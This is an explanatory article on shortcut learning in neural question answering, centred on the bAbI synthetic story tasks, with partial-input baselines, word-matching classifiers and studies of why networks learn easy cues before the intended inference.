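# Shortcuts and reasoning in neural question answering on synthetic story benchmarks

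## Template-generated stories and what counts as a shortcut

Question answering is the task of answering questions about a text. Researchers use it to test whether a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, can reason about what it reads. This is hard to judge with human-written texts, because a single question may require grammar, general knowledge and inference. A synthetic story benchmark removes most of these complications. A program simulates a small world, fills sentence templates with its events (Mary goes to the kitchen, Mary picks up the football), and asks questions whose answers are already known from the simulation. The program can generate any number of stories, and its designers know the *intended inference*, the steps that lead from each story to each answer.

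Models often score near 100% on synthetic story benchmarks, but they may not be performing the intended inference. A generator with few templates produces stories with regularities, and a model can learn to answer from those instead.

The best-known benchmark of this kind is bAbI, a set of 20 tasks that Facebook's AI research group released in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015). It is still in use. *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) used it to test a system that pairs a large language model with a program that learns logical rules.

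### The bAbI generator

The simulator works like a text adventure game. It contains people, places and objects, each with a state, such as where it is, what it carries or whether it is hungry. People act through a short list of commands, including *go*, *get*, *drop*, *give* and *put*. A few constraints keep the story coherent, so nobody can pick up something that someone else is holding or drop something they do not have. Each task uses only the commands it needs. Task 1 uses only *go*, and task 2 adds *get* and *drop*. A story can be as short as three commands, such as "joe go playground; bob go office; joe get football".

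A small grammar then turns the commands into English. It varies the wording, so *get* may become "picked up", "got", "grabbed" or "took", and in some tasks it replaces a name with a pronoun. The correct answer comes from the state of the simulated world, so nobody has to label anything by hand.

The resulting language has only about 150 words, and each task typically has 4 actors, 6 locations and 3 objects. According to the web page *Deconstructing bAbI Task 1*, Task 1 has just 19 words and five ways of stating that a person moved, which makes 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 possible sentences. There are 200 training stories of ten statements each, so each possible sentence appears about seventeen times on average. The test stories therefore contain the same sentences as the training stories, arranged in a different order.

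Weston and colleagues took software testing as their pattern. Each task should check one skill in the simplest way possible, and as independently of the others as possible. The tasks fall into these groups:

| Tasks | What a question requires | Sample question (answer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Chaining one, two or three facts | Where was the apple before the kitchen? (office) |
| 4–5 | Telling apart who or what stands in which relation | What is the bedroom north of? (bathroom) |
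| 6–8 | Yes/no answers, counting, lists | How many objects is Daniel holding? (two) |
| 9–10 | Negation and uncertainty | Is John in the classroom? (maybe) |
| 11–13 | Pronouns and joint subjects | Where is Daniel? (studio) |
| 14 | Expressions of time | Where was Julie before the park? (school) |
| 15–16 | Simple deduction and induction | What is Gertrude afraid of? (wolves) |
| 17–18 | Relative position and size | Will the box fit in the suitcase? (yes) |
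| 19 | Finding a path | How do you go from den to kitchen? (west, north) |
| 20 | Motives | Why did John go to the kitchen? (hungry) |

Every answer is a single word or a short list and is scored as either right or wrong. Weston and colleagues trained models on 1,000 questions per task, tested them on another 1,000, and counted a task as passed at 95% accuracy. They call both the pass mark and the number of training questions arbitrary.

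### One question, worked through

*Reasoning in Vector Space* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2015) reprints a story from task 2, which requires two facts. The story is shown below in simplified wording, with the answers that a very crude rule would give. The rule is to name the last place the story mentions.

| Line | Event or question | Correct answer | Last place mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mary goes to the kitchen | | |
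| 2 | Sandra goes to the office | | |
| 3 | Mary picks up the football | | |
| 4 | Mary goes to the garden | | |
| 5 | Where is the football? | garden | garden |
| 6 | John goes to the office | | |
| 7 | Sandra goes to the garden | | |
| 8 | Where is the football? | garden | garden |
| 9 | Mary drops the football | | |
| 10 | Mary goes to the kitchen | | |
| 11 | Where is the football? | garden | kitchen |

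Lee and colleagues spell out the three bits of common sense behind the intended inference. A person is in only one place at a time, an object goes where its holder goes, and a dropped object stays put until somebody takes it. For the question at line 5, Mary has the football (line 3) and is in the garden (line 4), so the football is in the garden. Lines 3 and 4 are the *supporting facts*, the sentences that the answer depends on, and lines 1 and 2 are *distractors*. By line 11 the supporting facts are lines 4 and 9, because Mary dropped the football (line 9) and the last place she had entered before that was the garden (line 4). Line 10 is a misleading distractor, since it puts Mary in a new place after she dropped the football.

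Distractors make up most of a typical story. In task 2, a question follows an average of 15.5 sentences, according to *Dyna-bAbI* (Tamari, Richardson and colleagues, 2021), and only two of those are supporting facts. In task 3, three of about 52 sentences are supporting facts.

The crude rule gets lines 5 and 8 right, but it gets line 8 right only because Sandra happens to have walked into the garden. If the question had come straight after line 6, the rule would have given the answer "office". It gets line 11 wrong, and since the same generator produced line 11 and the rest, the rule would presumably lose a lot of points over the whole of task 2. But if someone changed one setting so that every story stopped as soon as the holder of the object had moved, the same rule would score 100%. Whether a rule works as a shortcut therefore depends partly on the generator.

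### Shortcuts, easy tasks and efficient rules

A *shortcut* is a rule that gives the right answer on most stories from one generator without the intended inference, but fails on other valid stories. The general idea comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which sorts the rules a network might learn by the data they work on. Some rules fail even on the training data. Overfitted rules work on the training data but fail on new examples of the same kind. Shortcuts work on both and fail only on data that differ systematically from the training data, where the intended solution still works.

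In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the shapes by their position, so its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved them. Rules based on shape, position or even the number of white pixels would all have worked on new pictures generated like the training ones. An *in-distribution test*, one drawn from the same source with the same settings as the training data, therefore can't show which rule a network has learned. Tamari and colleagues point out that the original bAbI has only in-distribution tests.

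A model can solve an easy task without taking a shortcut. In task 1, the latest sentence about Mary's movements gives her location. A model that finds this sentence and reads off the place has done everything the designers asked, though one can object that they asked for little.

An efficient rule is also not a shortcut if it is always correct. For task 2, one could read the story backwards to the last sentence about the football. If somebody picks it up in that sentence, the answer is that person's latest location. If somebody drops it, the answer is the last place that person entered before the drop. This rule ignores most of the story and keeps no record of where anyone else is, but it gives the right answer on every valid task 2 story, including at line 11.

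Lee and colleagues built something equally compact by hand. They give each person, object and place a vector of length 1, and store "the football belongs to Mary" as the matrix *fm*ᵀ and "Mary belongs to the garden" as *mg*ᵀ. Multiplying the two gives

*fm*ᵀ · *mg*ᵀ = *f*(*m*ᵀ*m*)*g*ᵀ = *fg*ᵀ,

because *m*ᵀ*m* = 1, and *fg*ᵀ is the code for "the football belongs to the garden". Methods in this style, with extra machinery for position and path finding, reached 100% on 18 of the 20 tasks, 99.8% on task 5 and 99.5% on task 16. The missing fractions seem to be the fault of the data. A few task 5 stories carry wrong answers, and some task 16 questions have evidence for two answers: if two lions are green and a third is yellow, the colour of a fourth lion is anyone's guess.

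Current papers use the word "shortcut" in two senses. In *SenseMath* (2026), a test of number sense in language models, a shortcut is a quicker way to calculate, and knowing when to use one counts as a skill. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, applies the word to statistical correlations and surface heuristics that mimic reasoning without the underlying computation. The survey's sense is closer to the one that matters for story benchmarks, but applying it requires knowing what happens inside the model, which is hard to observe. Defining a shortcut by its failures is more practical, because anyone can test for one by writing a story on which it should fail.

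A *cue* is any feature of a story or question that correlates with the answer, such as the last place mentioned. Finding a cue in a benchmark does not show that a particular model uses it.

### Chance level and the majority answer

An accuracy figure means little unless we know what a model could score without reading. *Chance level* is the expected score from guessing uniformly at random, which is one divided by the number of possible answers. It is 1/6, or 16.7%, with six locations and 50% for a yes/no question. Chance level stays the same even when some answers are correct more often than others, as *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) notes, because a uniform guess is equally likely to pick any answer.

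When some answers are more common than others, a model can beat chance by always giving the most common one. If "garden" is correct for 30 questions out of 100, a model that always answers "garden" scores 30%, nearly twice chance. If "no" is correct for 65 yes/no questions out of 100, always answering "no" scores 65%. This score is called the *majority-answer baseline*.

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) use a baseline accuracy of *A*₀ = max(1/*K*, *A*_majority), where *K* is the number of possible answers and *A*_majority is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. They flag a simple rule as a plausible shortcut if its accuracy exceeds *A*₀ by at least 0.2 and the difference is statistically significant. This test would also flag the backward-reading rule for task 2, even though that rule is correct. To show that a flagged rule is a shortcut,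 someone still has to find a valid story for which it gives the wrong answer.

Chance accuracy differs between bAbI tasks, which affects how the early scores should be interpreted. Weston and colleagues tested an LSTM, a network that reads a text in order and keeps a running summary. It scored 20% on task 2 and 48% on the yes/no questions of task 6. Both scores are close to chance, even though the second is more than twice the first. The standard memory network of the time scored 100% on task 2 but only 47% on the yes/no questions. Weston and colleagues attribute this to a scoring function too simple to relate the question, the supporting fact and the answer "yes" or "no" together. A version with an extra layer scored 100% on the yes/no questions.

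Beating both baselines is still weak evidence of inference, because models trained with the question or the story removed can also beat them on some tasks.

### How the tasks came to count as solved

Four kinds of model recur in this research. A *memory network* stores each sentence of a story separately, picks the one that best matches the question, then picks another that best matches the question and the first pick together, and finally chooses an answer. A *recurrent entity network* has a fixed set of memory slots and updates the relevant ones after each sentence, so one slot may come to hold Mary's location. A *pretrained transformer* uses the network design behind today's language models and learns from a large body of ordinary text before training on any of the stories. *Large language models* are much bigger transformers that can write out their reasoning before answering. Zhong and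 colleagues train them to do this by rewarding correct final answers.

In 2015 the best memory network of Weston and colleagues averaged 93% over the 20 tasks and passed 16 of them, failing only counting (85%), lists (91%), relative position (65%) and path finding (36%). Its training data marked the supporting facts for each question. The LSTM, trained only on the answers, averaged 49% and passed no tasks, while a simple word-matching baseline averaged 34%. The difference in training matters for shortcuts because marked facts push a model towards the sentences that the designers had in mind, while a model trained on answers alone can learn any rule that fits them.

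A year later, Henaff, Weston and colleagues (2016), in *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks*, reported the first model to pass all 20 tasks, with a mean error of 0.5% and no marked facts. The statement that bAbI is solved is based on this result, but the model was trained on 10,000 examples per task, ten times the original number. Training was also run ten times for each task, and only the run that did best on separate validation data was kept. With 1,000 examples, the same network failed 15 tasks and had a mean error of 29.6%; on task 2 it got more than half the questions wrong. Henaff and colleagues describe the 1,000-example setting as an open problem.

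The tenfold increase in examples may have helped because the intended inference takes many examples to learn. But more examples from the same generator also make its regularities easier to pick up, and the two accuracy figures alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Pretrained transformers later exceeded 99% accuracy on the original tasks as well, though Tamari and colleagues found that they did much worse on stories combining skills from separate tasks.

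Weston and colleagues cautioned from the start that a learner that solves their tasks "is not necessarily close to full reasoning". They put more weight on failure, arguing that a model that fails one of the tasks will probably also fail real problems that need the same kind of reasoning. But they also designed the tasks so that both success and failure would give unequivocal feedback about what a system can do. Success gives such feedback only if no shortcut can reach the pass mark, and with a mark of 95%, any rule that is wrong on no more than one question in twenty will pass.

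## Answers predictable from the question alone or the story alone

If a model can often answer correctly without reading the question, the benchmark contains cues that make the question unnecessary. Researchers test for such cues with a *partial-input baseline*, a model trained and tested with the question or the story removed or scrambled. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) ran this test on bAbI. Their model reached at least 50% accuracy on 14 of the 20 tasks without the right question.

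### How the test works

Kaushik and Lipton used a key-value memory network, a memory network that consults the stored story three times before it answers. The test has four steps:

1. Train the network on the original stories and questions, and measure its accuracy on the test set.
2. For the story-only version, give each story a random question but keep the original answer. A story that came with "Where is Mary?" (bathroom) may now come with "Where is John?", and "bathroom" still counts as correct.
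3. For the question-only version, keep each question with its answer and randomize the story.
4. Train the same kind of network again on each altered dataset, test it on data altered in the same way, and compare the better of the two scores with the score from step 1.

The retraining is essential because a network trained on normal data would answer the random question and fail. With retraining, it can learn to ignore the question and use whatever else predicts the answer.

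### The results on bAbI

The table shows accuracy in per cent. For comparison, the last column gives the range for five recurrent networks given both the story and the question and trained on 1,000 questions per task. One is the LSTM of Weston and colleagues, and the other four are from Smerity's *Epoch tuning through early stopping for bAbi RNN in Keras* (2015).

| Task | Full input | Question only | Story only | Five recurrent networks, full input |
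|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 One fact | 100 | 18 | 53 | 48–53 |
| 2 Two facts | 100 | 17 | 86 | 20–37 |
| 3 Three facts | 39 | 22 | 60 | 20–22 |
| 4 Two-way relations | 100 | 22 | 59 | 20–69 |
| 5 Three-way relations | 99 | 34 | 31 | 33–70 |
| 6 Yes/no | 100 | 50 | 48 | 45–51 |
| 7 Counting | 94 | 48 | 85 | 49–79 |
| 8 Lists | 97 | 34 | 79 | 41–77 |
| 9 Negation | 99 | 64 | 63 | 59–64 |
| 10 Uncertainty | 98 | 44 | 47 | 43–48 |
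| 11 Pronouns | 94 | 17 | 71 | 72–75 |
| 12 Joint subjects | 100 | 15 | 74 | 71–77 |
| 13 Pronouns for pairs | 94 | 18 | 94 | 94 |
| 14 Time | 96 | 18 | 50 | 20–35 |
| 15 Deduction | 100 | 34 | 64 | 21–54 |
| 16 Induction | 48 | 26 | 47 | 23–51 |
| 17 Position | 57 | 48 | 48 | 49–52 |
| 18 Size | 93 | 91 | 53 | 52–91 |
| 19 Path finding | 30 | 10 | 21 | 7–12 |
| 20 Motives | 100 | 70 | 100 | 91–98 |

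The story alone was as good as the full input on tasks 13 and 20, and the question alone was nearly as good on task 18.

Because chance level differs between tasks, a story-only score of 50% means more on some tasks than on others. The question-only scores help to distinguish these cases, because a model that sees only the question can always give the most common answer. Its score therefore reflects at least the *answer prior*, which is how often each answer is correct, ignoring the story. On 12 of the 14 tasks, the story-only score was at least 30 points above the question-only score. The exceptions are tasks 9 and 18, which both have yes/no questions. On task 9, the two partial versions and most of the recurrent networks scored about 64%, and they may all have been answering "no" every time.

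### Why the answers are predictable

Kaushik and Lipton did not trace their scores to specific features of the story generator. The explanations here are inferences from sample stories, and some are better supported than others.

Task 20 is the clearest case. In the copy of the stories hosted by Hugging Face, an online collection of models and datasets, hungry people go to the kitchen, tired people to the bedroom and bored people to the garden. The question is always about the latest event, so that event is enough to predict both the question and the answer. If a story ends with "Yann is tired", the question is where Yann will go, and the answer is the bedroom. If it ends with Antoine going to the bedroom, the question is why he went there, and the answer is that he was tired. Many "why" questions can also be answered without the story, since people go to the bedroom because they are tired.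 This probably explains much of the 70% question-only score.

In task 18, objects seem to keep the same relative sizes from story to story. The sample data in Smerity's write-up, *Question answering on the Facebook bAbi dataset using recurrent neural networks*, include the question "Does the suitcase fit in the chocolate?" three times in a row, each time with the answer no. If chocolates are smaller than suitcases in every story, a model can learn this answer from the question alone. Smerity also found that only 654 of the 1,000 training examples for this task were distinct. No complete example appeared in both the training and test data, so memorizing whole examples would not have helped, but a model that ignores the story could still reuse an answer when the same question recurred with a different story.

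In task 1, the answer is easier to guess from the story alone when fewer people have been mentioned. There is a question after every two sentences, so the first question can only concern the one or two people mentioned so far. Suppose the generator picks people and places uniformly at random, and each question is equally likely to be about anyone already mentioned. Naming the place with the most people in it would then be correct 69% of the time on the first question, 46% on the fifth, and 53% on average. The average exactly matches the story-only score, though this may be partly luck. The simpler rule of naming the last place mentioned would average 48%.

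Task 13 makes guessing even easier because people move in pairs. After "Daniel and Sandra journeyed to the office. Then they went to the garden", the answer is the garden whether the question is about Daniel or Sandra. A score of 94% would follow if most questions are about the pair that has just moved.

The 86% on task 2 is harder to explain. In the sample task 2 stories from Weston and colleagues and from Smerity's write-up, the football is the only object anyone handles, so the question has to be about the football. But a model would still have to work out who has the football and where that person went, which is the intended inference. If many task 2 stories are like this, the story-only score shows that the questions are predictable, but it doesn't show that a model can avoid the reasoning.

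Counting how often each pattern occurs in the released stories would test these explanations. Reading the generator's code would be less conclusive because, according to GitHub's *bAbI tasks*, the public version is a rewrite that cannot reproduce the released data exactly.

### How far the scores can be trusted

On task 3, the network scored 60% with random questions but only 39% with the real ones. Real questions cannot lower the best achievable score, since a network can learn to ignore them, so the full model must have trained badly. The comparison is therefore useless for task 3 and may mislead on other tasks where the full model was weak. On task 16, for example, the story-only version came within a point of the full model, but the full model scored only 48%. The memory network of Weston and colleagues, trained with the supporting facts marked, scored 100%.

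On task 2, a network without the question scored 86%, which is hard to explain. The five recurrent networks had both the story and the question but scored only 20% to 37%, and a similar rerun on GitHub reached 30%.

Recurrent networks may be bad at finding the relevant sentences in long stories. Smerity notes that they can reach 100% accuracy on many tasks when they receive only the supporting facts. A memory network that finds the right sentences without being given the question could therefore do better than a recurrent network that is given the question but fails to find those sentences.

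The amount of training data may also differ. *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (2021) reports that two stronger reading models scored 60% and 42% on task 2 after training on 900 examples. With 9,000 examples, many models scored 100% on bAbI tasks. Kaushik and Lipton do not state how many examples they used, but their full model's 100% on task 2 suggests they used the larger version of the dataset. The 86% is therefore possible, but no other evidence supports it. There seems to be no published rerun of the partial-input tests on bAbI, so the story-only figures for tasks 2 and 3 come from one implementation.

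The evidence is better for the short stories of tasks 1, 11, 12 and 13, which average six sentences according to *What's my model inside of?* (2024). On these tasks, all five recurrent networks scored within six points of the story-only network, even though they were also given the question, and on task 13 they all scored 94%. Networks that had learned to ignore the question would score this way, although models with equal accuracy can give different answers. Similarly, two of Smerity's networks scored 91% on task 18, the same as the question-only network.

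Weak full models also affect a related test in the same study. The Children's Book Test consists of 20 consecutive sentences from a children's book, followed by a 21st with a word missing, and a model picks the missing word from ten candidates. Kaushik and Lipton trained a memory network on all 20 sentences and another on only the last one:

| Missing word | All 20 sentences | Last sentence only |
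|---|---|---|
| Name | 22.6% | 22.8% |
| Common noun | 31.6% | 24.8% |
| Verb | 48.8% | 45.0% |
| Preposition | 34.1% | 37.9% |

Except on common nouns, adding the other 19 sentences made little difference or even hurt. Kaushik and Lipton conclude that a benchmark with long passages may need much less reading than it appears to. But this network was poor at the task, and the last-sentence result may mostly reflect its inability to use the rest of the passage. On names, a different network in the same study scored 74.9% with the full input and 50.6% with only the 21st sentence, so the preceding text clearly helps a model that can use it.

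### A high score does not convict the full model

The story-only network and the full network are different models, so the full network may have learned to use the question even where the story-only network can answer without it. It must have done so for some questions on task 2, where it scored 14 points higher than the story-only network.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether natural language inference models ignore context. In this task a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, a large dataset of such pairs, a model that saw only the hypothesis scored 70%, against 91% for a model that saw both. Srikanth and Rudinger took examples that a simple baseline could already answer, in most cases without the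 premise, and rewrote the context so that the correct label changed. For the hypothesis that a girl is riding her ox in a desert, they replaced a premise set in a green field with one set in the Sahara, so a model that ignored the premise would keep its old answer and be wrong.

Researchers edited 600 examples from SNLI and a related dataset. The full model got 75% to 90% right for every type of edit except those that changed the label from "neither" to "implied", where it got only 42%. So it generally used the premise, though not reliably.

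Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, reached a more mixed conclusion with ten datasets. They replaced one part of each input with the corresponding part of another example and found that how much models rely on the remaining part depends mainly on the dataset. Finding out whether a particular model uses a cue therefore requires a controlled test of that model.

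### Language models that see only the answer options

Researchers can run a partial-input test on a large language model without retraining it, by removing the question from each multiple-choice item and including a few solved examples in the prompt. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested four open models this way on three benchmarks of science, general knowledge and common sense. Given only the options, the models beat the majority-answer baseline in 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, by up to 33 percentage points. The highest score was 58.5%, on HellaSwag, where people wrote the correct options and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Differences in style may have revealed the answers.

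Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations:

- **Memorized answers.** They showed the models the question with four blank or identical options, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. The models barely beat the baseline, and only once, so there was no strong evidence of memorization.
- **Options that look right on their own.** They asked the models to judge each option separately. On two of the benchmarks this worked less well than showing all the options together, which suggests that the models were comparing them.
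- **Guessing the question.** They asked the models to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. This was about as accurate as choosing from the options directly.

The last explanation complicates the usual interpretation of a partial-input score. Balepur and colleagues examined 50 cases in which one model had picked the correct option by this method. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the question the model had written, and 42% of those 43 questions had the same meaning as the original. A model that reconstructs the question and answers it has used relevant knowledge, much like a model that realizes a story with only one object must be about that object. But more than half of the 43 questions did not match the original, and Balepur and colleagues conclude that guessing the question cannot account for the whole effect.

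The models in that study answered immediately. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including models that write out their reasoning before answering. Given only the answer options, the worst reasoning model did better than the best non-reasoning model. The strongest model scored 13 points above random guessing.

They also measured how much the options help when the question is present. If a model answers a fraction *A*_free of the questions correctly without options, and guesses at random among *k* options on the rest, its expected score is *A*_free + (1 − *A*_free)/*k*. They call any accuracy beyond this exploitation:

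*E* = *A*_options − [*A*_free + (1 − *A*_free)/*k*].

A model that scores 60% without the four answer options should score 70% with them, because guessing would get a quarter of the remaining 40% right. If it scores 90% instead, *E* is the 20-point difference. Nearly every model had a positive *E*, and reasoning models generally had a larger one.

"Exploitation" is a loaded word for checking each option against an equation, which is correct reasoning, although it doesn't solve the problem that a user without options would have. The options-only scores are stronger evidence of cues. They fell when "none of the above" replaced one option in each question, which was the correct option in a quarter of cases. The reasoning models' average lead shrank from 12.6 to 5.3 points. But these models chose "none of the above" 56% of the time, often because their reasoning treated the question as a possible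 trick, so some of the drop reflects a new bias. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

Raman and colleagues recommend having models work out an answer before they are given the options. Using harder wrong options did not reliably solve the problem. bAbI avoids this problem because it lists no options, although a model soon learns which six places can be answers.

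### A low score does not clear the benchmark

Kaushik and Lipton also tested SQuAD, a set of questions that people wrote about short passages. The overlap between predicted and correct answers was 79% with both the passage and the question, 15% with the passage alone and 4% with the question alone. They concluded that SQuAD was unusually well designed.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, argue that such conclusions go too far. A cue can be spread over both parts of the input, so that neither part is any use alone. To demonstrate this, they added one code word to each premise in SNLI and another to each hypothesis. The combination gives the label:

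| Word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | implied | neither | contradicted |
| C | contradicted | implied | neither |
| E | neither | contradicted | implied |

Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so a model that sees only one gets no information about the label from it. A model that sees both can look up the label and score 100% without understanding either sentence.

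Feng and colleagues found a milder version of this in the real SNLI data. A model that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, which solved about 15% of the remaining examples. In one case, the word "camera" helped the model to label "The young boy is crying" as contradicted. In similar training examples, children near a camera were smiling. No human reader would accept "camera" as a reason, and a test that removed the whole premise could not have detected the cue.

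Story benchmarks can also contain cues that depend on both the story and the question. For example, a rule might find the last sentence that shares a name with the question and copy the place from it. This rule is correct on task 1, but it can be a shortcut on other tasks, and neither a question-only nor a story-only model could reveal it.

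## Matching words between question and story

Finding the last sentence that shares a name with the question is a form of word matching. A cruder form ignores sentence order. It keeps every sentence that shares a word with the question, then gives the answer that usually accompanied the words in those sentences during training. Weston and colleagues used this method in their N-gram classifier, the word-matching baseline that averaged 34% on bAbI.

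### The N-gram classifier

An N-gram is a run of N consecutive words, so "goes to the" is a 3-gram. The classifier works in three steps:

1. Discard every sentence of the story that has no word in common with the question.
2. List the N-grams in the remaining sentences, without noting which sentence came first.
3. Add up the weights that link these N-grams to each possible answer, and choose the answer with the highest total. The weights come from training.

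The first step helps, since the classifier did worse when it used all the sentences. After that step, the question plays no further part.

The method works on the sample story for task 20. John is hungry, goes to the kitchen and grabs an apple. The story ends with "Daniel is hungry", the only sentence that shares a word with the question, "Where does Daniel go?" In training, "hungry" on its own would usually have come with the answer "kitchen", so the classifier correctly answers "kitchen". This is hardly a shortcut, because the designers wanted models to learn that hungry people go to the kitchen.

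The method fails on the earlier task 2 story, in which Mary goes to the kitchen, Sandra goes to the office, Mary picks up the football and Mary goes to the garden. The question is "Where is the football?" If common words like "the" don't count as matches, only "Mary picks up the football" remains, and it names no place. If they do count, all four sentences remain, and the classifier has three places to choose from but no record of which came last. The football and the garden are connected only through Mary, whose name is not in the question. A memory network can make this connection by searching again with the first sentence it finds, so matching words can be one step of the intended inference.

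The table compares some of the classifier's scores, in per cent, with the question-only scores of Kaushik and Lipton. Their network was different and probably had more training data, so the comparison is rough.

| Task | N-gram classifier | Question only |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Motives | 76 | 70 |
| 7 Counting | 52 | 48 |
| 4 Two-way relations | 50 | 22 |
| 1 One fact | 36 | 18 |
| 2 Two facts | 2 | 17 |

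A model given only the question came within six points of the word-matching classifier's 76% on task 20 and 52% on task 7, so matching seems to add little on those tasks. It seems to contribute more on tasks 1 and 4, where the classifier scored about twice as high as the question-only model.

The 2% on task 2 is far below chance, so the classifier must have been wrong in some systematic way, which Weston and colleagues do not explain. The score shows that this classifier cannot do task 2. But matching rules that also use sentence order, like the one that solves task 1, might still do well on bAbI despite this classifier's low average.

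### A task built to defeat a bag of words

A bag of words is a list of the words in a text that ignores their order. Weston and colleagues designed task 4 so that this would not be enough. In the sample story, the office is north of the bedroom and the bedroom is north of the bathroom. There are two questions:

- What is north of the bedroom? (office)
- What is the bedroom north of? (bathroom)

Both questions contain the same words, so the N-gram classifier keeps the same sentences for both and gives the same answer, which can be right for at most one of them. The classifier scored 50% on this task, as expected if it always narrowed the choice to the two correct rooms, though it may have reached that score another way.

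The memory networks had a similar problem when they treated sentences as bags of words. One version scored 69% on task 4, and 100% once it also used sequences of up to three words.

### Why a network learns the trick

A bag-of-words model cannot succeed on Task 4. On many other questions, word matching and the intended inference both give the right answer, and a network could learn either. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied this choice in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*. They used altered natural text based on SQuAD's human-written questions, not generated stories.

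Two datasets were built so that every question has one version that can be solved with a shortcut and another that requires recognizing a paraphrase. The paraphrases were made by machine-translating sentences from English into German, then Chinese, then back into English.

| Trick | Shortcut version | Challenging version | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the only person, time or place that fits "who", "when" or "where" | No other sentence mentions anything of the right type | Other sentences do | 7,072 |
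| Pick the sentence that shares the most words with the question | The passage contains the original answer sentence and a paraphrase of it | The passage contains only the paraphrase | 8,514 |

One question in the first dataset is "When did Luther graduate?" In the challenging passage, he enters university in 1501 and receives his master's degree in 1506. The only year in the shortcut passage is 1506, so a model can answer without connecting "graduate" to "received his master's degree".

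The separation was imperfect. Lai and colleagues checked 80 questions by hand and found 76 answerable. Six of the 36 answerable challenging questions did not need the paraphrase.

They trained BiDAF, a small reading network, and BERT, a pretrained transformer, on data in which the share of shortcut questions ranged from 0% to 90%, in steps of ten points. They tested every model separately on shortcut and challenging questions and scored it by F1, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct answers. On the first dataset, BiDAF's score on challenging questions fell from 69% with no shortcut questions in training to 55% when they made up 90%. Its score on shortcut questions changed much less. BERT did better overall but followed the same pattern, as did both models on the second dataset.

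Lai and colleagues conclude that shortcut questions make it harder for a model to learn to recognize paraphrases. But the training set stayed the same size, so adding shortcut questions also meant removing challenging ones. When 90% of the questions were shortcuts, only about 630 of the 6,306 training questions in the first dataset were challenging. Some of the 14-point drop may be due to having fewer challenging questions to learn from. Training a model on those 630 questions alone would help separate this effect from that of the shortcut questions.

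### Which kind of question comes first

Lai and colleagues also measured how hard each kind of question is to learn. On the first dataset, BERT took 250 steps to reach an F1 of 90% on its training questions when they were all shortcut questions, and 350 when they were all challenging. In another test, they blocked part of BERT's last layer so that only some of its units could influence the answer. BERT needed 96 units to reach 91% on shortcut questions and 384 on challenging ones.

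When the training data contained both shortcut and challenging questions, the models learned the shortcut questions first in every setting. With 10% shortcut questions, the gap between BiDAF's scores on shortcut and challenging questions peaked at 27 points, then shrank to 24 as its score on challenging questions rose above 60%. With 90% shortcut questions, its score on challenging questions barely changed for 800 steps after the early gains.

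Their proposed explanation is that networks learn easy tricks early because each training step changes the network in a direction that reduces its average error, and an easy trick reduces that error quickly. If the trick answers 90% of the questions, little error is left to push the network towards anything harder, whereas most of the error remains if the trick answers only 10%.

Guessing accounts for part of the gap in the first dataset. A model that picks a date at random gets half of the "when" questions right if the passage has two dates, and all of them if it has one. Lai and colleagues therefore made another version in which they randomly replaced answers in the challenging passages, such as "Beyonce" with "America", so that "who" no longer indicated that the answer was a person. After training on challenging questions alone, the models did about equally well on challenging and shortcut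 questions, but adding shortcut questions to the training data still widened the gap.

Tricks also differ in how early a network learns them. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained models on natural-text questions that several tricks could solve, then tested them on questions that only one trick could solve. When the answer was a phrase from the passage, the models learned to look in the first sentence before they learned to match words. On multiple-choice questions, they first preferred the option with the most words in common with the passage and question. Later they relied more on single words that were common in correct options, such as "and". Shinoda and colleagues suggest that transformers can compare words from the start but need hundreds of training steps to learn which words are common in a particular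 dataset's correct options.

These results fit other evidence that neural networks learn simple statistics before complex ones. Early in training, for example, a language model's predictions mostly follow how common each word is. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on how networks change during training, cites this evidence and also suggests that networks may simply favour the most frequent patterns in their data. Frequency alone would not easily explain why Lai and colleagues' models learned shortcut questions first even when these were only 10% of the training set.

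The closest evidence from generated stories comes from Zhong and colleagues, who trained language models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on ExploreToM, a set of stories about what characters know and believe. Both sizes scored 93% to 96%. On OpenToM, where their audit found no shortcuts, the larger model scored about six points higher. The researchers suggest that models need little capacity to learn simple rules, which would agree with the BERT result. But scores near 95% also leave little room for a larger model to improve.

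### Counting mentions

Lai and colleagues' second dataset has another possible cue. Its shortcut passages contain the answer twice, in the original sentence and in the paraphrase, while its challenging passages may contain it only once. A model could do better on the shortcut passages just by favouring words that the passage repeats.

*The Goldilocks Principle* (2015), which introduced the Children's Book Test, included a *mention count* baseline that picks the candidate appearing most often in the passage. *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (2017) found this rule no better than random guessing on two natural-text datasets whose questions require facts from several documents. Choosing the candidate that had most often been correct in training scored 39% on one dataset and 58% on the other.

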